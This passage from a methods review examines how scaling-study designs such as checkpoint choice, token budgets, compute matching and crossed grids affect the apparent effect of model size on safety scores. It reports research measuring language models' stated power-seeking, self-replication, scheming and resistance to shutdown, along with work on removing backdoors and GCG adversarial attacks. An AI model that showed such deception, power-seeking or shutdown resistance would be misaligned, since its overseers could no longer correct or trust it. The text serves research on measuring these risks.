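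Godey and colleagues fitted the law's size term to the models with at least 410 million parameters and extrapolated it to the smaller ones. The small models' final checkpoints were on average 8% worse than predicted, and their best checkpoints about 4% worse. Roughly half of the shortfall therefore arose after the best checkpoint, so comparing final checkpoints makes size look more helpful than comparing best checkpoints does.

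They attribute the decline to the output layer, which scores every possible next token. If the model is d numbers wide, the weight matrix in that layer has a rank of at most d, which limits the predictions it can express. To test whether this limit matters, they froze several larger models and trained new output layers of restricted rank on top. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. Pythia 70M and 160M are below that threshold, since they are only 512 and 768 numbers wide.

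This is good evidence that a narrow output layer limits the performance of small models, but weaker evidence that it causes their late decline. The output weights changed abruptly at about the time performance dropped, but the study did not test whether widening a small model's output layer would prevent the drop.

Researchers can avoid this confound by comparing each model size at its best checkpoint, provided they choose every checkpoint by the same rule and use different data for the choice than for the final test. Otherwise the comparison favours the models with the noisiest scores.

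van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing both the starting weights and the order of the text. At every size except 410M, accuracy fell somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the late decline isn't a quirk of the original runs. Final accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two of the ten 410M runs, whose loss had spiked during training. Individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

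The added seeds stop at 410M because of cost. Above that size, each Pythia model has one run on the original text and one on a version with duplicates removed. The deduplicated version has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it saw nearly half of it twice.

### Equal tokens per parameter

A suite can instead train each model on an amount of text proportional to its size. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained the seven *Cerebras-GPT* models, which have 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They used the same collection of text as Pythia, the Pile, so comparing the two suites shows how much the design affects the apparent benefit of size.

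| Suite | Step in size | Training tokens | Loss on the Pile | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8B to 12B | 300B at both sizes | 1.720 to 1.582 | 51.3% to 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7B to 13B | 53B to 257B | 1.834 to 1.572 | 46.2% to 57.0% |

A similar step in size raises accuracy by 4.9 points in Pythia and by 10.8 points in Cerebras-GPT. The largest models in the two suites trained on similar amounts of text and have similar scores. Most of the difference in gains comes from the 2.7B Cerebras model, which trained on less than a fifth as much text as its Pythia counterpart. The suites also differ in tokenization and some details of architecture, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

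Models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter can still differ in other training settings. The smallest Cerebras model used batches of about 246,000 tokens, and the largest used batches of up to 2.2 million. The learning rate decayed linearly for four of the seven sizes and followed a cosine curve for the other three.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger suite at 100 tokens per parameter to test whether small experiments can identify the best training text for a larger model. The suite has 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, 25 mixtures of training text and three seeds. The ranking of mixtures at 150M parameters correctly predicted which of two mixtures was better at 1B about 80% of the time.

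The 25 mixtures also let a researcher check whether a trend with size appears on all of them or depends on the text. But no analysis of the finished models can separate the effect of size from that of tokens. If D = 100N, then log D is log N plus a constant, so a regression cannot estimate separate effects for the two. Magnusson and colleagues adapted a forecasting method that has separate terms for parameters and tokens, and because of this problem they had to replace those terms with a single term for computation.

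Their seeds also provide less information about small models than the total number suggests, because below 1B parameters the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned computation. Only the 1B models have three finished runs to show how much scores vary by chance, and their standard deviation was as high as 2 percentage points for some mixtures.

### Equal computation

In a matched-compute design, every size gets the same training compute, so a larger model trains on less text. With 10^20 operations, a 500M model can train on about 33 billion tokens and a 2B model on about 8 billion, or 67 and 4 tokens per parameter. Comparing these two models shows which size makes better use of that compute, but it mixes the effect of a fourfold increase in size with that of a roughly fourfold decrease in text.

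Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models in this way, 85 on each of three text collections, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each budget they found the split between model size and amount of training text that gave the lowest loss. They then compared these compute-optimal models across budgets.

One of their tests, on AI risk, used questions from Anthropic that ask whether a model agrees with statements, for example that it wants more power or does not want to be shut down. They grouped the questions into five clusters and measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answers.

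| Cluster | Examples of the risky answers | Change in probability for each tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Wanting more computing power or more capabilities | Rises |
| Influence | Wanting power, wealth or popularity | Rises |
| Self-replication | Wanting to copy itself or build AIs with the same goals | Rises |
| Scheming | Being willing to deceive users, or to gain power discreetly | 0.00, −0.06 and +0.02 points on the three collections |
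| Incorrigibility | Resisting shutdown, changes to its goals or monitoring | −0.03, −0.29 and −0.39 points |

Held and colleagues also compared each cluster with self-improvement. Influence and self-replication rose at about the same rate as self-improvement, while scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to it on all three collections. They conclude that larger-scale pre-training strengthens tendencies tied to capability and influence but doesn't by itself produce adversarial ones.

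That conclusion rests on small changes in small models. Even the steepest decline is less than 0.8 points over the whole range of budgets. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of only about 0.9 billion parameters. The models also had no post-training, and the probability that such a model assigns to a statement only weakly predicts how an assistant built from it would act.

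The slopes also describe the joint effect of model size and the amount of training text, because both grow along the compute-optimal path. Held and colleagues separated the two in another test, which compared loss on English from different countries. The gaps between countries changed when they increased model size at a fixed number of tokens. When they trained a 40M model on more tokens, all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed the same, so size seems to have driven the changes. It is unclear how far the fixed-token models had trained, since the paper gives their budget as 10 billion tokens in one place and about 500 million in another. The paper reports no such separation for the AI-risk questions, although the released models would allow one.

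### Crossing size with tokens

A crossed grid includes a model for every combination of size and training token count. The smallest grid has four models. Suppose they get these scores on a safety test.

| | 20B tokens | 200B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200M parameters | 40 | 46 |
| 2B parameters | 44 | 58 |

Let n be 0 for the small model and 1 for the large one, and let d be 0 for the short training and 1 for the long. The scores then follow

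score = 40 + 4n + 6d + 8nd.

A tenfold increase in size adds 4 points after short training and 12 after long training. The interaction is the extra 8 points that size adds when training is ten times longer. Because the interaction is large, the researcher should report both effects of size instead of averaging them. The same four scores show what each of the simpler designs would have found.

| Design | Small model | Large model | Apparent effect of size |
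|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens, short training | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Equal tokens, long training | 46 | 58 | +12 |
| Equal tokens per parameter (100) | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Equal computation | 46 | 44 | −2 |

The interaction here is positive, so the benefit of size is still growing with training. Finding where that growth stops would take a third column with still longer training. If the interaction were zero, a matched-token comparison would give the same answer at either token count. If it were negative, the small model would be catching up.

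The extra models can add little compute. By the usual estimate of 6ND, the four runs take 2.4 × 10^19, 2.4 × 10^20 (twice) and 2.4 × 10^21 operations. The large model with long training accounts for 83% of the total, so a researcher who had already planned the equal-ratio pair would need only about 20% more compute for the whole grid. Finer steps require more compute. A grid with four sizes and four token counts, each double the one before, takes 3.5 times as much as its largest run.

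Noise is a bigger obstacle. If runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect of size at each matched token count has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 4. An interaction of 8 points is only two standard errors from zero. Training two more seeds for each of the three models that take the least compute would reduce the interaction's standard error to 2.8 points and increase total computation by about a third.

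Michaelov and Bergen's study of inverse scaling used a grid of this kind, with Pythia checkpoints in place of finished runs. Training each cell separately removes the problem of unfinished schedules, but every cell still needs suitable settings. In the suite that Held and colleagues trained, the rule for choosing learning rates failed for small models with large token budgets. They had to give those models smaller batches, and they think the resulting settings were probably not the best. In a grid, poor settings for these models would make small models seem unable to benefit from more text.

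### Equal results instead of equal effort

All these designs fix the training and compare the results. A researcher can instead set a target result and measure how much training each model size needs to reach it. This avoids having to choose a stopping point, which caused much of the difficulty with fine-tuned models. A model that learns slowly is then recorded as needing more training, whereas after a fixed number of steps it could look resistant.

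Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring safety in this way. For each risk, the effort needed to reach a fixed target follows

B(N) = a · N^α,

where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does. At equal tokens, pre-training compute is proportional to N, so safety training would then take up a shrinking share of the total.

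Canale first applied this to public data from Howe and colleagues, who had built spam classifiers from eight Pythia models. In each training round, an automated attack called GCG searched for added text that would fool the classifier, and the classifier then trained on the results. Canale counted the computation, including the attack's search, needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value.

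The computation grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of pre-training compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

But the training recipe varied with size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attack increased from its weakest to its strongest setting over each run. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which may have increased the compute they needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the varying recipe lowered the exponent. In another set of runs, the classifiers trained against a weaker attack and none reached the target against GCG, so an exponent reflects the training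 method as well as the risk.

Canale then ran new experiments on Qwen2.5, using the same fine-tuning recipe for every size. Canale tested the first three risks below on base models from 0.5B to 72B, and the backdoor on instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 14B. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once.

| Behaviour to correct | Target | Exponent | Interval |
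|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated wishes, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 |
| Backdoor, when the trainer knows the trigger | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Backdoor, when the trainer doesn't know the trigger | At most 10% | No estimate | – |

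Each training example requires computation in proportion to N, so an exponent of 1 means that every size needs the same number of examples. Larger models clearly needed fewer examples for the first two behaviours. For the next two, the results don't establish whether larger models needed more or fewer. When the trainer didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor at only one of five sizes, too few successes to estimate a trend.

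A fixed target can favour models that start close to it. Before any correction, the 0.5B model chose false answers 53% of the time and the 72B model 12%, so the larger model's rate had to fall only 2 points to reach the target. Canale checked for this effect by measuring how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate. The exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target when the results were read the same way, so much of the apparent advantage of size had come from the starting point. The exponent for risky wishes hardly changed, at 0.44.

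The exponents are also higher among the larger models tested. At 7B and above, they are 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky wishes, so extending the overall trend to even larger models would probably give estimates that are too low. A repeat on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B again gave exponents below 1 for both, but the result for risky wishes depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85.

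Measuring effort doesn't correct for differences in earlier training. The Pythia classifiers came from models trained on very different numbers of tokens per parameter, and the smallest models were already past their peak performance. Canale notes that the Qwen2.5 models also differ in their pre-training settings, so the trends across these released models can't be attributed to size alone.

### Checks for an existing result

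Most researchers can't train a new suite, but they can often test whether unequal convergence affects a trend they already have. If checkpoints are available, the easiest first step is to plot the score against training tokens for each model size. The token axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear axis a curve that gains the same amount with every doubling of tokens looks almost flat by the end.

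A flat learning curve doesn't rule out a later change. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions whose terms are common in the training text. No model size showed this pattern during the first 45% of training. It then appeared in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more and stayed largely absent from the smaller ones. The flat curves up to that point would have wrongly suggested that size made no difference.

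Papers can easily report the gain over the second half of training alongside each final score. *Screening Is Enough* used this number to help explain its outlying 4B model. That model was trained on 69 tokens per parameter, more than three times the compute-optimal ratio, yet its loss was still falling. The learning rate stayed constant after warmup, so the late gains didn't come from learning-rate decay. With a cosine schedule, some of the late gains would come from decay, making a large second-half gain harder to interpret.

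The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how much improvement remains. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the last doubling of tokens lowers loss by

(2^0.3658 − 1) · B/D^0.3658 ≈ 0.29 · B/D^0.3658,

where B/D^0.3658 is the data term at the end of training. Unlimited further text would therefore bring about 3.5 times the gain from the last doubling. If that gain was 0.02 for a small model and 0.05 for a large one, the gap between them could still widen by about 0.10. This works only for loss, and only while the law holds. It would fail for the small Pythia models, whose loss eventually rose.

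A more direct test is to double every model's training and see whether the trend changes. This takes twice the compute of the original runs if each model gets a new learning-rate schedule. Adding steps at the end of the old schedule takes less, but the learning rate may be too low by then for them to have any effect. Researchers without enough compute to double the training could halve it instead, which takes half the compute of the original runs. A trend that is the same after half the training is less likely to come from unequal convergence. Both the doubling and halving tests can miss an ability that appears only below some level of loss.

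Researchers can compare fine-tuned models of different sizes at the point where they have learned the task equally well. This requires measuring learning on the same scale for every model. Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment instead measured it relative to each model's own final score. They could have compared misalignment at the first checkpoint where each model's code fell below a fixed security score. Small models that never reach that score would drop out, which could bias the comparison towards unusually capable small models. The comparison would also exclude any effect that size has on misalignment by helping models learn the task better.

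Running more seeds shows how much of a trend could be due to chance. Two of the ten Pythia 410M runs were outliers, so a study with a single run at that size would have had a one in five chance of using one of them. In Canale's experiment on agreement with users, the first 72B run reached the target only at the end of training, so the training needed seemed to rise sharply between 32B and 72B. Two more runs at 72B reached it after 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14B and 32B models, and the jump disappeared. But more seeds can't reveal a problem that all the runs share, such as the shortage of examples in Carmichael's probe experiments.

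Researchers should also check whether each size had suitable training settings. Dey and colleagues retrained their five smallest models with maximal update parameterization, a set of rules that adjusts starting weights and learning rates to a model's width. This let them tune one 40M model and reuse its settings at every size. Going from 1.3B to 2.7B lowered loss by 0.163 in the original models and by 0.138 in the retrained ones. The original 2.7B model had done unusually well, which they attributed to a lucky choice of settings. Its result had made the benefit of size look almost a fifth larger.

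The retrained models also lay closer to a single trend line, with a typical deviation of 0.04% compared with 0.66% before. Since runs that differ only in seed vary by about 0.35%, some of that improvement must be luck. Even after retuning, a safety score may be closer to convergence at some sizes than at others, because researchers usually choose the settings that give the lowest loss.

Outsiders can't run any of the pre-training checks on a closed model. They have no checkpoints, usually don't know the number of parameters or tokens, and can't continue the model's pre-training. Open weights alone don't solve this, since many developers release only the finished model. Outsiders can still vary what they control, such as the number of examples used to train a monitor on the model's outputs, or the length of fine-tuning where the developer offers it. Without more information, size is only one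 possible reason for a difference between two closed models. Developers could help rule out other reasons, without releasing anything sensitive, by publishing safety scores from a few checkpoints at each size.
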